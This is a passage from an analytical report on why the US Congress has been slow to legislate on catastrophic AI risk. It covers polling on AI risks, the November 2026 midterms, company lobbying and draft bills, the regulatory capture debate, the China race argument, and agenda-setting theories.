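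Respondents could agree that there should be an off switch without weighing any trade-offs, because the question didn't mention who would pay for it or what Congress would have to put aside to require it. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. The institute guarded against this by also making people choose between policies. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and compulsory government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%. So the support is real, but its size depends on the wording. When the institute offered three arrangements for state laws on AI, only 16% of voters chose to bar states from regulating. When YouGov asked whether people supported or opposed the federal government blocking state laws, 31% supported it, 40% opposed it and 30% were unsure.

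Unlike these questions, a New York Times/Siena poll in October 2026 showed how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. It let voters name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But in NBC's exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to a Politico article cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

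| Kind of question | What the pollster asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% agree |
| Choice between two policies | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% choose standards |
| Rating of a named factor | AI and data centres as a factor in the respondent's vote | 56% say crucial or major |
| Open choice of one issue | The most important issue in deciding the respondent's vote | Under 0.5% say AI or data centres |

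The last two figures both concern votes, but one is more than a hundred times the other. A voter can call prices, corruption, immigration and AI all major factors but can name only one issue as the most important. NBC also named AI in its question, which reminds people of it. The 86% and the 56% therefore don't prove that AI is a top issue, since they measure agreement and a prompted rating rather than salience.

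The 0.5% can also understate AI's effect on an election, because an issue can matter without being at the top of many people's lists. If 1% of voters switch from one party to the other over AI, the margin between the two candidates moves by two points. But voters also have to see a difference between the candidates, and early in 2026 many saw none on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, "about the same" was more common for AI regulation (24%) than for any other area. A politician concerned only with votes would have had little reason to spend time on AI then, though a party that set itself apart on the issue might have gained.

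### Which AI risks worry voters

Low salience isn't due to a lack of worry, since the public is more worried than experts about AI in daily life. But people worry much less about extinction than about other harms. YouGov asked how concerned they were about each of the following:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
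| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

The comparison is slightly rough because YouGov asked about extinction in a separate question. Still, 37% of people were very concerned about the reinforcement of social biases, which worried people least of the 15 other harms on the list. The second row is also relevant to catastrophic risk, because far more people are very concerned about humans giving up oversight than about humans dying out. A politician who talked about keeping people in charge of AI would therefore have a larger audience than one who talked about extinction.

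An older survey helps explain the low figure for extinction. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters to rate 18 AI risks. The voters thought existential risks such as the collapse of civilization were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but would do more damage if they happened. People seldom choose a candidate because of a risk they consider improbable, even if they think it would be severe.

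Data centres are a much more immediate concern. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them, and only 14% expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. Jobs fall somewhere in between, because most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but fewer worry about losing their own. YouGov found that 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36% of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. Similarly, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, while 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot.

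### What warnings do to public concern

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. If they are right, a politician who warned of catastrophe would weaken the concerns that do win votes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

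Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content. All four groups then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were or how large their impact would be, depending on the experiment. The third experiment used all three measures.

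Headlines warning of existential risk modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

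These ratings measure concern, which need not fall when another problem takes up people's attention. A distraction effect might still appear when people have to choose between issues, such as when deciding which one to raise with their senator. Reading five headlines once also influences people much less than months of news coverage.

Trippenbach and colleagues made 1,063 Americans choose among 18 messages on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times, each time alongside a different set of others.

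Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well and had the most consistent results. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly but did better than those about existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those weapons could also kill millions, so the scale of a catastrophe can't be what puts people off. A weapon is probably easier to picture than an AI system that escapes control.

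The method gives only relative scores, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about extinction, and a single unpopular message can noticeably lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore win fewer votes than its score suggests.

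### Why prevention earns little credit

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a new law halves it. Over a House member's two-year term, the chance falls from about 2% to about 1%. In 98 of 100 such terms, there would have been no catastrophe even without the law. In one, the law prevents a catastrophe, but voters see only that nothing happened. In the last, a catastrophe happens despite the law, which then looks like a failure. The law's sponsor has halved the risk, but voters can't see the benefit in any of these outcomes.

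The drawbacks are easier to see than the benefit. Companies complain about delays, opponents predict that China will pull ahead, and a campaign group may spend money against the sponsor before the next election. The benefit is also spread over everyone in the world, including people who cannot vote for the sponsor. By contrast, residents can see when a moratorium on data centres stops construction nearby, and parents can notice whether a chatbot still talks to their child about suicide.

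This reasoning explains why politicians would prefer other AI issues, but not everything they do. Three states and the EU have passed laws on frontier AI, although catastrophic risk wasn't a leading issue for their voters. Congress also advances bills that sway almost no votes, such as those on AI and small businesses. So voters' indifference alone doesn't prevent a law. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when the public gives an issue little priority, elites and institutions mostly determine what happens. Low salience probably hinders a law most when someone powerful opposes it and no voters are pushing for it.

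Fear of blame gives politicians some reason to act, because a catastrophe that followed ignored warnings could end many careers. That incentive grows as a disaster within the next term seems more likely.

### The November 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent national issue. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, but it does not list loss of control among the campaign issues. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor article quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). They had a precedent in Abigail Spanberger, who won the Virginia governorship in 2025 by linking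 high power bills to the idea that data centres should "pay their fair share", according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

Local votes on data centres are the clearest evidence that an AI issue can move votes, because the measures were only about data centres. Voters went against data centres on 40 of 41 measures across ten states. The results may exaggerate how many people want a ban, though. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, respondents preferred a local ban to data centres with no AI rules by 57% to 21%, but preferred data centres with guardrails to a ban by 47% to 38%. Voters can't express a preference for guardrails on a ballot measure that offers only a ban or the status quo.

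The campaign money is harder to interpret. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $72.3 million on AI politics by Gage's count. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this. The other $44.4 million came from groups worried about AI safety and from populist groups that attack the industry's political influence.

| Group | What it wants | General-election results |
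|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Lost three competitive races, won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Four named Democrats won; one of five named Republicans won |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | To make the AI industry's money a political liability | All their targets lost |

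Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported no new donations for the last full quarter before the election, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind the Public First network, so money from frontier developers went to both sides.

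Party explains the election results better than any wish among voters to reward AI safety and punish the industry. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while nearly all its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it supported Republican Scott Singer against Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, and Moskowitz won. The populists' "11 for 11" record counts Senator Jon Husted twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans, in a very bad year for that party. Gage also warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave. A better test would compare each candidate whom these groups backed or attacked with candidates of the same party in similar districts where the groups spent nothing.

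Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support, which counts against the idea that catastrophic risk is a politically dangerous issue. His win shows that working on the issue need not end a career, but because the seat is safely Democratic, it shows little about whether the issue attracts voters.

Commentators disagreed about how much AI mattered. WilmerHale called it a newly prominent issue and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* said voters' anxiety about AI and technology contributed to the Democrats' victories. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because WilmerHale was describing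 what candidates talked about, while Hashim was explaining why people voted as they did. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that the two are linked, because AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, partly because members will be less afraid of the industry's campaign money after its defeats. The defeats would reduce that fear even if the money had made no difference to the results, because politicians act on what they believe moves votes. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. WilmerHale also predicts more scrutiny, including of how companies test models before release, but it advises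 companies under investigation, which gives it a commercial reason to tell them to prepare.

The midterms support the idea that voters' priorities shape what politicians talk about. Candidates focused on AI harms that voters could already feel and said little about catastrophic risk. A strong frontier AI law in 2027 would complicate this explanation, because voters would have helped bring about a law on a danger that few of them had based their votes on.

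### Whether more salience would help

Leicht argues that AI laws could get worse if voters cared more about AI, contrary to what many campaigners assume, because support for action would rise and fall with people's other grievances and politicians would fit AI into arguments they were already making. As an example, Leicht cites the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which extends their long campaign against corporate power to AI, and considers it ineffective. The platform of Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, takes a similar approach. It joined Sanders's push for regulation and public ownership, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.

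Leicht thinks this matters most for rules on frontier AI, where a badly designed law could do more harm than good. A heavy-handed law might lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. Leicht would therefore keep public attention away from such rules for as long as possible and let specialists from industry and from among its critics negotiate them. On jobs, where public attention is unavoidable, Leicht advises preparing sensible policies in advance.

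An obvious objection to Leicht's plan is that companies have no reason to compromise when the public isn't paying attention. Leicht accepts that advocates behave rationally when they respond to a hostile industry by stirring up the public, but answers that companies should expect this and settle early, because angry voters will later demand rules that are worse for the industry. Yet Leading the Future's donors put up more than $100 million to discourage regulation, which suggests that some of the industry preferred to fight. Leicht also admits to being troubled by the democratic objection that the plan delays the public's say on a matter that affects everyone.

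Trippenbach and colleagues argue that without salience, lawmakers won't act against entrenched interests, and that laws prompted by familiar harms can also reduce catastrophic risk. A chatbot's role in a teenager's suicide might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They concede that the effort could instead stop at age limits or symbolic bans.

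Both sides can point to events in late 2026. The local data centre measures fit Leicht's fears, since blocking a data centre in Ohio does not test a model trained elsewhere. The frontier bills that followed the election fit the hopes of Trippenbach and colleagues, because they deal with dangerous models even though the campaign had mostly been about other issues. Voters may also distinguish between policies more carefully than Leicht expects. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, they preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.

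## Testing whether lobbying, distrust and the race with China explain the gap

Much of what lawmakers hear about AI comes from the companies that build it. A member of Congress may hear a chief executive warn of disaster, and then hear the same company's lobbyist object to a bill meant to prevent one. The member may decide that the warning is a sales pitch or a trick to keep out competitors, or may believe it and conclude that the United States has to build the technology before China does. Any of these reactions could keep a well-informed legislature from acting.

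### Public warnings and private objections

If mixed messages from companies are holding Congress back, companies that warn of catastrophe should be opposing rules meant to prevent it, and bills should be stalling as a result. A company's opposition to a particular bill is weak evidence of this unless the company opposes the part that deals with the danger it has described.

Some of the contradiction arises because companies disagree with one another. In 2024 IBM urged lawmakers not to require licences for advanced AI models, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. It wanted the courts to hold developers and users liable for harm instead. One of its executives told a Senate briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk. IBM's position was consistent, since it did not share the fear. But OpenAI's chief executive had signed the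 extinction statement, so a senator who heard both companies could fairly have said that "the industry" was contradicting itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of catastrophe but often back different laws. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that in April 2026 they supported opposing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a disaster. By June, OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state measures, including a relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes another split in Massachusetts, where Google sided with OpenAI in a dispute over a proposal that large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The companies disagreed on this proposal even though the leaders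 of all three had signed the extinction statement.

Such a disagreement delayed a bill in the Senate. By the end of July, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Texas Republican and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Republican majority leader John Thune were close to proposing the bill. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk relayed. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public, which would have made it stricter. The company also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power that would have made the bill easier to enforce.

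The talks resumed in September. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had also voiced concerns. That same weekend, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly agreed that AI needed more oversight.

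Anthropic's own draft bill is the starkest case. The company had given it to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October, five weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July. Anthropic's draft would have let outside evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would have had to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it alone. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent. The draft set the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53, and it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Hashim did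 find it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and responds that a company circulating a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block training runs and releases. An aide who had read all three documents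 could reasonably have been unsure which one reflected the company's position.

Companies that warn of catastrophe resist some of the rules meant to prevent it, and at least once their objections delayed a bill. But lawmakers don't just wait for the companies to agree. December's frontier bills are much stricter than Anthropic's draft, and the Senate bill did not pass even though OpenAI was enthusiastic about it.

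### What lobbying disclosures can show

Federal lobbying disclosures record how much a company spent and which subjects it raised, but not which side it took, so a company that lists "AI safety standards" may want them tougher, weaker or removed. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and listed AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity among its subjects. OpenAI spent $1.2 million and listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

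Spending on lobbying is rising quickly. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. That total was 23% higher than in the second quarter, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Subtracting what Anthropic and OpenAI spent in that quarter leaves roughly $2.9 million for Nvidia, so nearly half of the money came from a supplier that profits when developers buy more chips. POGO quotes a campaigner who said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

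Meta, whose staff supplied few of the signatures on the employees' letter, spends more on lobbying than both frontier developers combined. It reported spending $5.99 million in the second quarter and, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), $5.9 million in the third. Much of that lobbying concerned child safety, privacy and energy, so the totals are weak evidence of Meta's view of catastrophic risk.

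Totals for "AI lobbying" are even harder to use. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The figure includes the whole fee from any filing that mentions AI, even if most of the work was on something else, and the search terms included "smart glasses" and "self-driving". It leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists but includes fees paid by opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection and paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

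Some of the influence does not appear in the disclosures. In 2025 American Edge, a group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the proposed ban on state AI regulation, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Individuals can also send conflicting signals. Greg Brockman of OpenAI is one of the largest funders of Leading the Future, but on 30 November he and Altman published a memo arguing for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

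### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's November proposals. He wrote that risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

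The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. A $5 million yearly audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion, but half of it at a startup with $10 million. A slowdown could also help the leaders by preserving the current ranking of companies. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both made this point. The charge could hold even if everyone involved is sincere. The investor Gavin Baker called Amodei surely sincere but still thought his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

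Other circumstances make the warnings easier to doubt. In mid-September Anthropic was about to file for a share sale that many expected to raise $100 billion, so its leaders were warning of disaster while asking investors for money. The company had suggested METR, a group that tests AI models, as an outside evaluator, but sceptics pointed to personal and financial ties between the two. Sacks also asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). The companies give an answer that is true but also convenient for all of them, that a developer that slows down alone loses its place to the others.

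Distrust of the companies is also common on the left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for opposing regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Other critics reject the talk of catastrophe. Leach draws on the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that companies overstate what AI can do and use the benefits of narrow, well-defined tools to justify building "everything machines". On this view, talk of future superintelligence makes the products look powerful and distracts from existing harms, such as the use of people's data without consent and the strain on water and energy. Leach cites Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, whom Google ousted after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of ever larger language models.

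Fear of catastrophe does not seem to be crowding out present harms in Congress. On Steptoe's August list, bills on present harms far outnumbered bills on catastrophe, and the only bill that had become law was about sexual images. Congress might have done more about present harms without the warnings of catastrophe, but there is no sign of that in the record.

### Who repeats the warning

The best reply to the capture charge is that people with less to gain say the same thing. Employees are only a partial example, since many probably own shares in their companies. But some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, according to VandeHei and Allen, and that is unlikely to raise the value of their shares. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, told the newsletter Transformer in October that people who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who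 is retired from the University of Toronto, was due to brief members of Congress in September. The reply is weaker because most academic AI researchers did not name catastrophe as their main worry in 2024, and Olson notes that many safety groups employ former staff of the AI companies or take money from funders focused on existential risk.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than giving a speech, and his resignation seems to have moved senators. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that some lawmakers were "jolted awake". LaCasse reported that the resignation had largely motivated the bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. The three had already been close to a bill in July, so the resignation can't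 have started their work, but it may have revived it. Sacks was suspicious even of this warning, and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Sacks's point about fixed costs is weak against rules that exempt smaller models. Amodei's outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, which would affect the few companies at the frontier but not a startup with a small model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act likewise applied only to models above a very high threshold of computing power. Sacks's point would become stronger if lawmakers extended the rules to smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous.

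Anthropic's October draft doesn't fit the charge well either. A lawyer quoted by Hashim pointed out that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. A cheap audit wouldn't keep anyone out of the market. The draft looks more like an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself from the government, which had imposed export controls on two of its models in June. That is also self-interest, but it leads to weaker rules rather than rules that only the largest companies can afford.

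### Whether distrust leads to inaction

If distrust explained the gap, the lawmakers who trust the companies least should also be doing the least about catastrophic risk, but in Congress they often aren't. Josh Hawley complained that AI corporations "do whatever they want", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), and he is a lead sponsor of a bill on risks that include loss of control. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Axios that people can't trust billionaires to keep them safe, which is an argument for having the government do it. Bernie Sanders distrusts the companies and wants to ban superintelligence.

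Others draw the opposite conclusion. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei in October to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers told Curi that executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Officials also objected because Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents only on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

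Distrust could explain more in the White House, where Sacks has influence, but the administration has been selective in its suspicion. In 2025, officials agreed with technology executives who wanted minimal regulation. When some of the same companies later asked for limits, officials began to speak of regulatory capture, although the earlier request had served the companies' interests at least as plainly. The simplest reading is that the administration already opposed regulation and found the charge of capture useful in arguing its position. Distrust can even lead to restrictions, as it did in June, when officials refused to accept Anthropic's assurance that the flaw in one of its models was minor.

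### The race with China

Like the warnings, the argument about China assumes that AI will be extremely powerful. It also assumes that China will build such systems whatever the United States does. On this view, the main danger is falling behind, and each new sign of AI's power is a reason to hurry.

Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance that China gets the most powerful systems first from 20% to 40%. The slowdown would remove two percentage points of one risk and add twenty of the other, so a person would favour it only if they thought losing control was more than ten times as bad. If China slowed down too, its chance of getting those systems first would stay at 20%, and the slowdown would be worthwhile to anyone who fears losing control at all. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether China would cooperate, and Olson reports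 that few expect it to.

Members of both parties cite the race with China to support very different policies. The examples below, except Cruz's, come from Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*.

| Member | Party | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie | Republican | Waiving environmental requirements for mineral refineries |
| Andy Barr | Republican | More coal power for data centres |
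| Jake Ellzey | Republican | Investment in energy for data centres |
| Ted Cruz | Republican | A ban on state AI regulation |
| Brian Mast | Republican | Location checks on exported chips |
| Gregory Meeks | Democrat | Limits on selling the most advanced chips to China |

None of these policies would make an American company less likely to lose control of its own model. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians use the story to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their merits. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that his colleagues kept repeating the phrase without a strategy. A researcher who counts talk of an AI "arms race" as concern about AI risk will therefore include a lot of talk about a different danger.

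If seeing AI as a race with China explains the gap, the members who talk most about the race should be the least willing to support rules against catastrophe, and such rules should fail when opponents bring up China. The January 2026 scores offer some support, since a third of the 21 members who took AGI seriously worried only or mostly about China. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025, at which executives asked for minimal regulation, was about "winning the AI race". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* says Cruz steered the hearing towards the idea that any regulation would turn the United States into Europe and hand victory to China, a marked change in tone from 2023.

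But the argument failed its clearest test, the Senate's 2025 vote on a ban on state AI regulation. Cruz's committee had promoted its part of that year's spending bill as a way of beating China, and American Edge's advertisements quoted a manufacturer who said, "we can't let China get the upper hand." The Senate still removed the ban almost unanimously. The vote shows that invoking China is not enough to stop regulation. It doesn't show that senators feared catastrophe more than they feared China, because many were probably thinking of children's safety or their states' powers.

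Worry about China also doesn't rule out worry about catastrophe. Nathaniel Moran, one of the members who raised the loss of human control at the June 2025 hearing on China, later became a lead sponsor of two bills on catastrophic risk. Someone can hold both worries because an AI system that nobody controls would threaten every country, no matter which one built it.

The race with China explains the gap better for the executive branch than for Congress. Trump made AI dominance the stated aim of federal policy in January 2025, and his action plan called for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". California and the European Union, which have no comparable duty to keep the United States ahead of China, have passed laws on frontier AI. That fits the explanation, but both also differ from Washington in their politics and in how easily they can pass laws.

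## Testing whether events and institutions explain the gap

Lack of knowledge, voters' priorities and lobbying change slowly, so they don't easily explain why Congress's attention to AI jumped in 2023 and again in the summer of 2026. Political scientists who study agendas would look for events that caused these jumps. They would look at who controls what a legislature votes on, and under which rules, to explain why the second jump had produced no law by December.

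### What four theories predict

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using the environment as his example. For years only specialists worry about a problem. Then alarming news alerts the public, who demand a solution. Interest fades as people learn what a solution would cost, and another problem takes its place, though agencies founded during the alarm may survive.

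In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon divided policymaking into three mostly independent "streams": problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the national mood. A law becomes likely when the three come together, usually for a short time that Kingdon called a policy window.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. During the stable periods, a small group of specialists and officials controls the policy. Outsiders break that control by changing how people see the issue or by taking it to a different committee, court or level of government.

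In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied what happens after disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. He found that such events affect policy more where organised groups are ready to use them.

| Theory | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
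|---|---|---|
| Downs | Attention jumps after alarming news, then falls within a few years | Attention that keeps rising |
| Kingdon | A law follows only where a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable | A law without a ready proposal, or no law when everything is in place |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Years of little change, then a lot at once | Small federal laws arriving steadily |
| Birkland | Harmful incidents raise the number of hearings and bills | Harmful incidents that leave the numbers unchanged |

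The theories are compatible with one another and hard to disprove after the fact. Whether or not Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, a follower of Kingdon can explain the result by saying that a policy window did or didn't open. The theories' predictions are useful only if researchers decide beforehand what counts as an event and what counts as a response.

### How to test the effect of an event

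A researcher first lists events and their dates before looking at any counts, to avoid choosing only events already known to have had an effect. The researcher then picks one indicator, such as AI hearings, and counts it over equal periods before and after each event. The periods should contain the same number of days in session, because Congress holds few hearings during a recess.

The same count for a subject that the event did not touch shows what would have happened anyway:

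effect = AI hearings after − (AI hearings before × growth in other hearings)

Suppose committees hold 4 AI hearings in the 60 days before an incident and 10 in the 60 days after it. Over the same periods, hearings on other technology subjects rise from 20 to 30, perhaps because members are back from a break. At that rate of growth, AI hearings would have risen from 4 to 6 anyway, so the incident accounts for at most 4 of the 10. The researcher can repeat the calculation for dates without an incident. If one in five of those dates shows an equally large rise, the rise after the incident is weak evidence that the incident had an effect.

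A longer period captures slower responses but also takes in other events. A chair can call a hearing within weeks, while a bill can take months to draft. With AI in 2026, even a month contained several other events.

### ChatGPT and Mythos

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so 2022 and 2023 work well as before and after periods. Witness appearances at AI hearings rose from 18 to 131, far more than chance or a change in the total number of hearings could explain. Other events of 2023 may have contributed, including the March open letter calling for a six-month pause and the extinction statement on 30 May. The extinction statement can't have prompted the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's first "Oversight of AI" hearing, which took place two weeks earlier, on 16 May.

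ChatGPT's release doesn't fit Birkland's definition well, because it did no obvious harm. Its novelty alone seems to have been enough to raise attention to AI in general (level 1).

Later events partly fit Downs's account. In Congress the number of witnesses had fallen by 2025, while the AI Safety Institute, founded during the first alarm, survived under a new name. Elsewhere attention kept growing. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, found that AI's share of substantive debate rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Over the same period, the part of the AI debate that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these shares shows that speech about AI and work rose from about 0.19% to 0.57% of substantive debate, which accounts for roughly 60% of the total rise in AI's share.

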